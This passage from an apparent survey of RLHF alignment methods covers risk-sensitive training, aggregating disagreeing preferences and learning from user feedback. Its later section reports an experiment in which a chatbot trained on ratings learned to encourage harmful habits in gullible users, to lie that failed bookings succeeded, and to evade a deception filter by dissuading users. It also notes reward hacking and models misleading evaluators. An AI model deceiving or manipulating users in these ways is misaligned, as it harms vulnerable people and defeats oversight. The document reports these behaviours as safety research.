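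Each RePULSe step takes about twice as long as a step of the other methods because two models generate samples. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the other methods twice as many updates. The comparison still depends on training for long enough. When they let the models drift further from the starting point, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell behind the methods with more updates. The second model is also a hazard, since its purpose is to produce harmful text and somebody could steal or leak it.

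### When the scores are wrong

Every method in this section uses a learned score to identify bad outputs. If the score is wrong, extra caution can make matters worse because it gives a small fraction of the data a large influence.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs per million, and the cost model misses 50 of them. If training removes 99% of the harm that the cost model can detect, about 10 detectable cases remain, along with the 50 it misses. Measured harm has fallen by 99% but actual harm by 94%, and the cost model can't detect over 80% of what is left. Making α smaller doesn't help, because the missed outputs have good scores and never appear among the worst.

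False alarms have the opposite effect. At α = 0.1, a harmless answer with a terrible score can count ten times as much in the CVaR as in the mean. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* analyses an attacker who flips up to $C$ of $K$ preference labels. Its upper bound on the total loss in performance has one term for ordinary noise, proportional to $\sqrt{K/\alpha}$, and one for the attack, proportional to $C/\alpha$. Going from the mean to the worst tenth multiplies the noise term by about 3 and the attack term by 10. The proposed defence gives less weight to comparisons where the reward estimate is most uncertain, because a false label would do the most damage there. The theory assumes that rewards are a linear function of known features, so it suggests a risk for language models but does not show that the defence would work for them.

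Errors at the top of the scale can be just as damaging. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that occasionally give an output an enormous score by mistake. RLHF relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty to keep the model from learning to produce such outputs, but the penalty can barely increase even when they become much more likely. Suppose a nonsensical output has a probability of one in a billion under the starting model and a mistaken reward of one million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand increases the mean reward by about 1,000 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.013.

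Zhang and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the *Rényi divergence*

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{a-1}\ln\sum_y \pi(y)^a\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-a},\qquad a>1$$

which reacts much more strongly when the probability of a single output rises by a large factor. With $a=2$, the divergence in the example is about 6.9, over 500 times the KL value.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with rewards made artificially extreme by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. With the KL penalty, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with the Rényi penalty it rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model rates highly. Zhang and colleagues concede that common reward models do not usually give such extreme scores on familiar prompts. The problem is more likely once training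 has pushed a model towards unusual text. Human judgements might also look different, because the "gold" standard in these tests was the stronger reward model.

### Small models and short answers

The largest model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, and many of the detailed results come from models with 3 billion or fewer. The models behind the leading chatbots are much larger. This matters because small models produce bad outputs often enough that they show up during training and can be counted in tests.

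Zhao and colleagues point out that a chatbot may answer billions of queries, so even a failure rate of one in a million is a serious risk. Their test of the 1-billion-parameter model used 10,000 answers of up to 100 tokens each, a sample with a 1% chance of containing even one failure that rare. They also expect failures to be harder to find in better starting models, which may leave the second model too few bad outputs to learn from.

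## Combining the preferences of different people

The methods in the previous section treat a harmful answer as harmful for everyone. But people also disagree about which answers are good, and a developer who pools their labels settles the disagreement, often without noticing. Suppose 90 per cent of users prefer a chatbot's answer A to its answer B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 10 per cent prefer B by 20. Answer B then has the higher average utility, at 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 units compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A.

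Training on pooled labels nevertheless favours A. If all users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, the majority pick A 73% of the time and the minority almost never do. Users therefore choose A in 0.9 × 0.73, or about 66%, of all comparisons, and a reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A 0.65 points above B. If the language model starts out giving both answers equally often and the drift penalty has a weight β of 0.1, it will choose A 99.9% of the time after training.

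A pooled reward is therefore not even an average of utilities. Someone who strongly prefers B can only pick it every time, so a preference of 20 units produces almost the same labels as one of 6, even though average utility is higher for B at 20 units and for A at 6 (0.9 against 0.6). However strongly the minority prefer B, the pooled reward cannot favor it until they make up about 32% of the labelers.

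*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns in training to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

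### The Borda count

With more than two possible responses, the outcome also depends on which other responses people see. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

The proof is short. Fitting the model means adjusting each score until a small change no longer improves the fit. At that point, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, every response $y$ satisfies

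$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $z$ is a random alternative. The left-hand side is the share of comparisons that $y$ actually wins, and the right-hand side is the share the model predicts. Since the right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, a higher Borda count always means a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each response its own score.

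Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everybody always chooses according to their ranking.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B, but B has the highest Borda count, and the fitted model predicts that only 42% would choose A over B. Without C, A would win. C might be just a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and language models produce many such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

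Many developers collect several labels per pair and clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A beats both other responses, so this step changes which answer the chatbot learns to give.

The Borda count has some merit as a compromise because it favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. It also ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every response. In the opening example the spread is unequal, because people disagree far more about B than about A.

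Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, and then averaging. The strength of a person's preferences therefore affects the result only through their ranking. The researchers also prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons do not always determine which response has the highest average utility, so a better algorithm cannot fix this in general.

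### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how serious the problem can become. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons grows without limit, and that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$. The parameter $s$ measures how reliably people choose what they like better.

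If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is about 2.5 for $s=5$ and 10 for $s=20$. To see where the first figure comes from, imagine that 1% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for every other. The remaining 99% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.004 for each of the others. The strong feelings of the few and the weak feelings of the many then balance, and every comparison comes out 50:50. No method can pick out the special response, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of the rest.

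RLHF without a drift penalty picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is at least about $s$ when $s$ is large, and never more than the square of the formula above. With the largest utility scaled to 1, the opening example has $s=20$. RLHF loses a factor of 2.0/0.9, or about 2.2, in that example, which is far below the worst case.

The drift penalty can make the distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which people mostly compare responses with one that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted scores then reflect how the other responses fare against it, and are a poor guide to how they compare with each other. The penalty keeps the model away from this popular response, so training selects among the rest using unreliable scores. In this case, the distortion grows exponentially with $s$.

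That bound applies only when the comparison data is very unlike the model's own output, so it matters more for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers than for those who collect new ones. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two distributions match. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later paper, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", which suggests a less negative conclusion.

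### Confident scores for contested answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models give similar scores to two answers when people disagree about them, as a developer might hope. It used two datasets that keep every annotator's label. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. With ties and slight preferences set aside, annotators disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

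Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and concluded that over three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous request, rather than carelessness. Length played a part in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Factual and other errors played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

They then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings, separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite ones. Skywork, an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters, gave the response it scored higher an 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Both models showed weaker preferences on the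 pairs without agreement, but the drop was much smaller than it should have been.

Later studies are consistent with this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models give clearly different scores to open-ended answers that people rate about equally, and that these models' scores correlate less with human ratings where annotators disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that hate-speech classifiers trained on aggregated labels are overconfident about borderline posts. It only hypothesizes that the same is true of reward models. With three annotators per post, its data also cannot distinguish a real difference in standards from one person misreading the post.

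### MaxMin-RLHF

The best-known remedy is to stop averaging over groups and train for the group that does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. If $\phi^*$ are the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u^*$ those of group $u$'s own reward model, then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

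where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how unusual its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features that describe a response. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the further the pooled model must be from what it wants. A second step turns this into a minimum loss of reward for the group after training.

The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It compares the pooled model with one tailored to a single group, and no single model, including a max-min model, can match that standard for two groups that want different things. The result supports giving different people different answers at least as strongly as it supports using a max-min model.

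The objective itself is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. Developers rarely know the groups, so the algorithm looks for them.

1. Choose the number of groups, and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all their choices.
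3. Refit each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeat the last two steps until the assignments settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model, update the language model with PPO to raise that group's reward, and repeat.

The second step works only if the dataset records who gave which label.

In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences hardly conflict.

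The larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and annotators that GPT-4 simulated from written preferences. With 60 training annotators split evenly between two groups, the algorithm sorted all of them into the correct group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how accurate a single reward model is when one group outnumbers the other. With equal groups, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A developer who tested it on users in the same ten-to-one proportion would still measure an overall accuracy of about 69%, no lower than with equal groups.

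The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred each trained model to the original Tulu2-7B. In the last column, the second group is the minority.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

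The evidence that the lopsided single reward hurts the minority is convincing, because the minority lost out in all three pairs. The evidence for max-min's advantage is less convincing. Max-min was trained on groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, where the gaps range from 1 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, chance alone can easily shift a win rate by 7 points.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF serves the minority worse as its share of the data shrinks. The objective still prioritizes the minority, but a reward model learned from few labels predicts its preferences poorly. The paper proposes learning one representation of the responses for all groups, so that the small group's labels are needed only to learn what is distinctive about its preferences.

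### Reweighting, distributions and personal rewards

*Group-robust* methods take the groups as given. The version that the survey *RLHF* (2025) describes builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{g} w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{D_g}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the training loss on the comparisons $D_g$ of group $g$, and an imaginary adversary picks weights $w_g$ that add up to one. (The survey's version also penalises drift.) The adversary resembles the one behind CVaR, but raises the weight of groups instead of outcomes. A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts the group's choices, not how unhappy its members are. If members of a group choose at random, their loss can't fall below ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the model does. For a group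 that is 90% predictable, the minimum is about 0.33. The adversary may therefore end up putting all the weight on people whom training cannot help.

Two papers change the reinforcement-learning step. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each answer relative to the reward scale of the preference group it was meant for, so answers for a group whose scores are generally low don't automatically count as failures. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) optimises the rewards for different preferences separately, because pooling them gives each preference influence in proportion to its frequency in the data.

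A *distributional* reward model keeps one model but records the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues let it predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and train it on

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version predicts probabilities for a fixed list of utility values. The developer can then maximise a low quantile of the distribution, which penalises answers that please some people and appal others.

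They tested this on a dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They counted how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards. The ordinary model did so in 25% of cases. The second distributional version did so in 32% of cases when they used its mean, but in only 13% when they used its 1% quantile. Its accuracy on harmless prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The benefit came from cautiously using the low quantile, which the extra information made possible. The conflict here was between two instructions to labelers, which is probably easier to detect than a conflict between people.

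Zhang and colleagues found that their distributional models distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did. They improved AUROC by 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this line of work with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

*Personalisation* avoids the compromise. In the opening example, giving A to those who want A and B to those who want B yields an average of 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9 units, more than any single answer can. A separate reward model for each user would need far too much data, so most methods assume that people differ in only a few ways. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL, which places users and responses in a common space and assumes that people prefer responses close to their *ideal point*. If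 every ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes, a handful of comparisons from a new user is enough to estimate the mixture.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also does not help when one decision affects everybody, such as which patient receives a kidney.

### Voting over whole policies

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) skips the reward score. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy:

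$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

If one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote, the policy always gives that answer. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then each answer loses to one other by two to one, and the policy gives each a third of the time. With a single reward, the three would tie, and sampling noise could decide between them.

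Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, with or without the drift penalty. But NLHF does no better than RLHF in the opening example. A wins 66% of comparisons there, so NLHF always gives A and loses the same factor of 2.2.

Voting theory also reveals a simpler defect in reward models that describe responses with a limited set of features. The usual fitting methods can score an answer below one that everyone likes less, because getting a few comparisons wrong can improve the fit to the rest of the data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses a rule based on Copeland's voting method that prevents this when the reward is a weighted sum of features, and looks for ways to relax that restriction.

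Better data may help more than a better rule for combining preferences. With only one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell whether people are indifferent or sharply divided, but Halpern and colleagues report that two per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking people to compare three responses at a time. Both proposals cost little compared with training a model, provided the developer keeps each person's answers together.

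### Harsanyi and Rawls

Even if we knew everyone's utilities perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that population weighting, consensus, max-min and letting users choose all reflect different moral priorities.

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi defended averages with a thought experiment in which someone chooses between two societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the chosen one. A rational person would pick the society with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its members because the chances are equal. In 1955 Harsanyi added a theorem that doesn't depend on the thought experiment. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities,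 though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used a similar "veil of ignorance" to reach a different conclusion. He denied that people behind the veil have any basis for assigning probabilities. Because they are choosing the terms on which they will live their whole lives, and some outcomes would be intolerable, they would protect the worst position first and accept inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged. Rawls objected that utilitarians, in adding up gains and losses, ignore that these belong to separate people, and that one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss.

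Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by such a rule. Someone who always guarded against the worst possibility would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash. Applied to society, the rule would mean sacrificing large benefits for almost everybody to obtain a tiny one for the worst-off. Rawls answered that he had proposed the principle for a society's basic institutions, and for goods such as rights and income, not for small everyday choices.

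Both arguments are weaker when applied to a reward model. Harsanyi's average requires utilities that reflect how people choose between gambles and that are comparable across people, but a Bradley-Terry score reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another. On Rawls's own account, there is no special reason to apply max-min to the length of a chatbot's replies, though there may be one if the system decides who receives a welfare benefit.

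The rules give very different results in the opening example if the chatbot may mix its answers and utility is zero for anyone who gets the answer they like less.

| Rule | How often it gives B | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled reward | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Highest average utility | 100% | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Highest average, at least 0.5 for each group | 50% | 0.5 | 10 | 1.45 |
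| Highest geometric mean | 10% | 0.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Max-min | 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The geometric mean here weights each group by its size. It averages logarithms across people, as the growth rate does across successive rounds of a gamble, so both penalise outcomes near zero. Max-min gives B, the answer the minority prefers, less often than any other rule except the pooled reward, because the minority values B so highly that it catches up with the majority after only a few B answers. If the minority preferred B by just 1 unit, max-min would give B half the time.

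### Where max-min goes wrong

That result depends on where each group's zero lies, which comparisons don't determine. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores can change whether it is the worst-off group, so "worst-off" has no meaning until a developer fixes a reference point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

Max-min training gives a minority no protection if the groups are badly drawn. Suppose a developer divides the users in the opening example by age, and one in ten users in each age group wants B. Each group's pooled reward model then scores A 0.65 points above B, so max-min training gives everyone A.

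Splitting users into ever smaller groups creates the opposite problem. If 100 groups are equally satisfied, with a true average reward of 1, and each estimate has a typical error of 0.2, the lowest estimate will be around 0.5. Training then focuses on the group whose reward happened to be most underestimated.

Noisy groups can stall the whole procedure. If a group's labels are random, its reward model gives every answer about the same score. Its reward, measured as a gain over the starting model, stays near zero, so it remains the worst-off group no matter how training proceeds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves when a question returns later or in different words. This separates noise from dissent better than weighting annotators by their agreement with the majority, but it may also discount the views of people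 who find the questions hard.

People may also misreport what they want, because under max-min they can get more of it by seeming harder to please. If the minority in the opening example persuaded the developer that they preferred B by 1 unit rather than 20, the chatbot would give B 50% of the time instead of 4.8%. If the developer inferred preferences from comparisons, the minority could do this by picking B only 73% of the time.

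People can manipulate the Borda count in a different way. In the example with three answers, B wins although 60% of people like A best. If those people falsely claim to prefer C to B, the Borda counts become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A wins.

Max-min works worst when a small gain for a few people means a large loss for everyone else. Suppose 100 out of a million users have a utility of 1 and the others have 10. A change to the model would raise the 100 to 1.1 and lower everyone else to 2. Under max-min, this change is an improvement, even though the 100 users gain 10 units in total and the others lose about 8 million.

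A less extreme rule avoids this. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the limit of a family of rules with an exponent $p$. A standard family of this kind is the power mean

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_u w_u U_u^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $w_u$ is the population share of group $u$ and $U_u$ its utility. The average is the case $p=1$, the geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and max-min is the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity. In the example with a million users, the rule rejects the change until $p$ falls to about −14. A developer can thus give considerable priority to the worst-off without accepting every trade that max-min would.

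### Maximising the average above a floor

Another compromise is to maximise average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a convenient way to compute it in August 2026. They describe each choice $z$ between two responses by the difference $\alpha_z$ in their features, and person $n$'s preferences by a list of weights $\theta_n$ on those features. A model with weights $\theta$ then has the *impact*

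$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

which is the average change in features it brings about compared with tossing a coin for each choice. Person $n$'s gain over the coin toss is $\theta_n^{\top}\psi$. Gains are a complicated function of the model's parameters but a linear function of its impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set. The problem therefore becomes

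$$\max_{\psi}\;\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n^{\top}\psi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_n^{\top}\psi\ge b_n\ \text{ for every person } n$$

which standard optimisation software can solve. The solution is the same as maximising a weighted sum of utilities with extra weight for the people whose floor $b_n$ would otherwise be violated. Setting every floor to the highest level that all can reach together gives max-min as a special case.

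A floor over many questions is easier to meet than a floor on each one. Suppose the majority cares a lot about one question, the minority cares a lot about another, and each group is nearly indifferent about the other's question. If a model follows each group's preference on the question that group cares about, both end up far better off than they would with coin tosses, although each loses slightly on the other question.

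Wojtowicz and colleagues also study a *random dictatorship*, which in effect answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Nobody can gain by lying to it, because exaggerating a preference has no effect. But because it ignores how strongly people care, it can do very badly when a few people care intensely and the rest hardly at all. In the opening example, it would give B 10% of the time and average 1.01 instead of 2.0.

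Ordinary RLHF is provably just as hard to manipulate if labelers are perfectly consistent and the training questions match those in use. This is compatible with the Borda count trick because the two results describe different systems. The proof concerns a model that chooses each answer with the probability the fitted scores predict. The trick works on a model optimised so strongly that it gives the top-scoring answer nearly every time, and this strong optimisation makes lying worthwhile.

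An empirical test used separate preferences fitted for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Maximizing the average, pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from a small number of people whose wishes were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

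The guarantee covers people's estimated preferences, which the study reduced to 15 features. It does not protect people who care about some other feature, or people who took no part in the labeling. The developer also has to choose the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a question of governance and leave it open, but they note that the choice of labelers in anonymous RLHF already distributes harm among people.

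## Learning from users after release

Methods for combining preferences usually treat the group of people as fixed. But many developers keep learning from their users after release, through thumbs-up ratings, logged conversations or records of who comes back. The model's behaviour then affects the data for its next round of training, and the average score can go up because the model served somebody badly. For example, someone who gets bad answers may leave, which removes a low score from the next average, or someone may like a harmful answer and give it a high score.

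### Harm to the few who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to harm a small minority of users if this earned it good ratings. In the main setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot about being tempted to give in to a problem such as gambling or drug use. The chatbot also sees notes about the user's history and character. For "gameable" users, these notes imply that the person is gullible or depends too much on the chatbot, and such users reward replies that encourage the habit. The other users seem independent and reward sound advice.

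Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeated four steps.

1. The chatbot replies to a batch of new users.
2. Another language model plays each user and rates the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become thumbs-up examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth become thumbs-down examples.
4. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and needs no matched pairs, updates the chatbot.

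The chatbot became harmful within a few rounds when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, it still learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

For example, suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate a harmful reply 9 and a sound one 3, while the others rate a harmful reply 2 and a sound one 8. Sound advice for everybody then averages 7.90, and harmful replies for everybody average 2.14. Giving harmful replies only to the gameable users and sound advice to the rest averages 8.02. The gain over sound advice for everybody is only 0.12, but nothing in the objective counteracts it. The third step may amplify the effect. If all the conversations with gameable users landed in the top sixteenth, 2% of users would supply 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

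With these ratings, a harmful reply earns a higher rating on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable, so the chatbot needs good clues about which users are. In one variant, half the users were gameable and both kinds opened the conversation in the same way, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A clue this weak, 3.75 times as common among gameable users as among the others, raises the probability that a user is gameable from 50% to 79%. If only 2% of users were gameable, the same clue would raise the probability to just 7%, and harmful replies would no longer earn higher ratings on average. The 2% result therefore probably depends on the unusually clear notes.

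The chatbot can also learn whom to target from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In another variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. Deleting descriptions of vulnerable people from a chatbot's memory would not be enough to prevent this targeting.

### Remedies and tests that missed it

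Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Adding the filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, even though the filter's instructions listed hiding errors as a form of deception. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from the borderline cases that remained.

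A developer running the usual tests would not have noticed the harm. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) and one of toxic language. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores of chatbots that were still harmful in therapy conversations. These results make sense because the test prompts contained none of the clues that set off the harmful replies.

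The experiment used simulated users, whose character traits were much more obvious than those of most real people. It also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is now a small and old model. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful under similar training, so the effect is not limited to one model. But today's chatbots are far more capable, and may be better both at recognising gullible users and at refusing to exploit them. The experiment shows that targeting can emerge from ordinary training on ratings, but not how often it does.

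Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether their answers were correct. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of cases of so-called AI psychosis at one large medical center involved patients in their first psychotic episode. The last two findings fit the assumption that some users are much more vulnerable than others, but they don't show whether training on user feedback made the chatbots worse.

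Paid annotators are a safer source of ratings in one respect. A model normally has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

### When badly served users leave

In the therapy experiment, the harmed users stay and give good ratings. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study users who leave when a system serves them badly. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

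$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss (a measure of how badly the model serves it), $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average loss over everyone who is still there.

In one of their examples, a system has a single setting $\theta$. The ideal setting is +1 for group A and −1 for group B. A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their ideal, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals the mean of all users' ideals. Suppose 600 people from A and 400 from B start using the system, and the same numbers join in every later round.

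| Rounds completed | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Average loss | B's loss | Share of B who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0.96 | 1.44 | 24% |
| 1 | 916 | 495 | 35% | 0.91 | 1.69 | 19% |
| 3 | 1,414 | 468 | 25% | 0.75 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 5 | 2,032 | 437 | 18% | 0.58 | 2.71 | 7% |

At first, the setting is 0.2, slightly closer to what A wants. More people from B leave, so the next setting is 0.3, and so on. After five rounds, B makes up only 18% of users, though 40% of newcomers still belong to it. The company would see no sign of a problem in its average loss, which would fall by 39%, or in its user base, which would more than double.

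The groups don't even have to differ in size. With equal numbers of newcomers, a setting of 0 serves both groups equally well and keeps them the same size, but this balance is unstable because any small chance imbalance grows by about 10% per round.

### A loss that protects unknown groups

Max-min training could prevent this if the developer knew who belonged to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't, and use a *distributionally robust* loss. As with CVaR, an imaginary adversary may give more weight to the users with the highest losses. The adversary's budget depends on $\alpha_{\min}$, the share of the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. The robust loss is

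$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\Big\},\qquad C=\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2+1}$$

where $\ell$ is a user's loss. Losses below the threshold $\eta$ don't count, and losses above it count more than proportionally because of the square.

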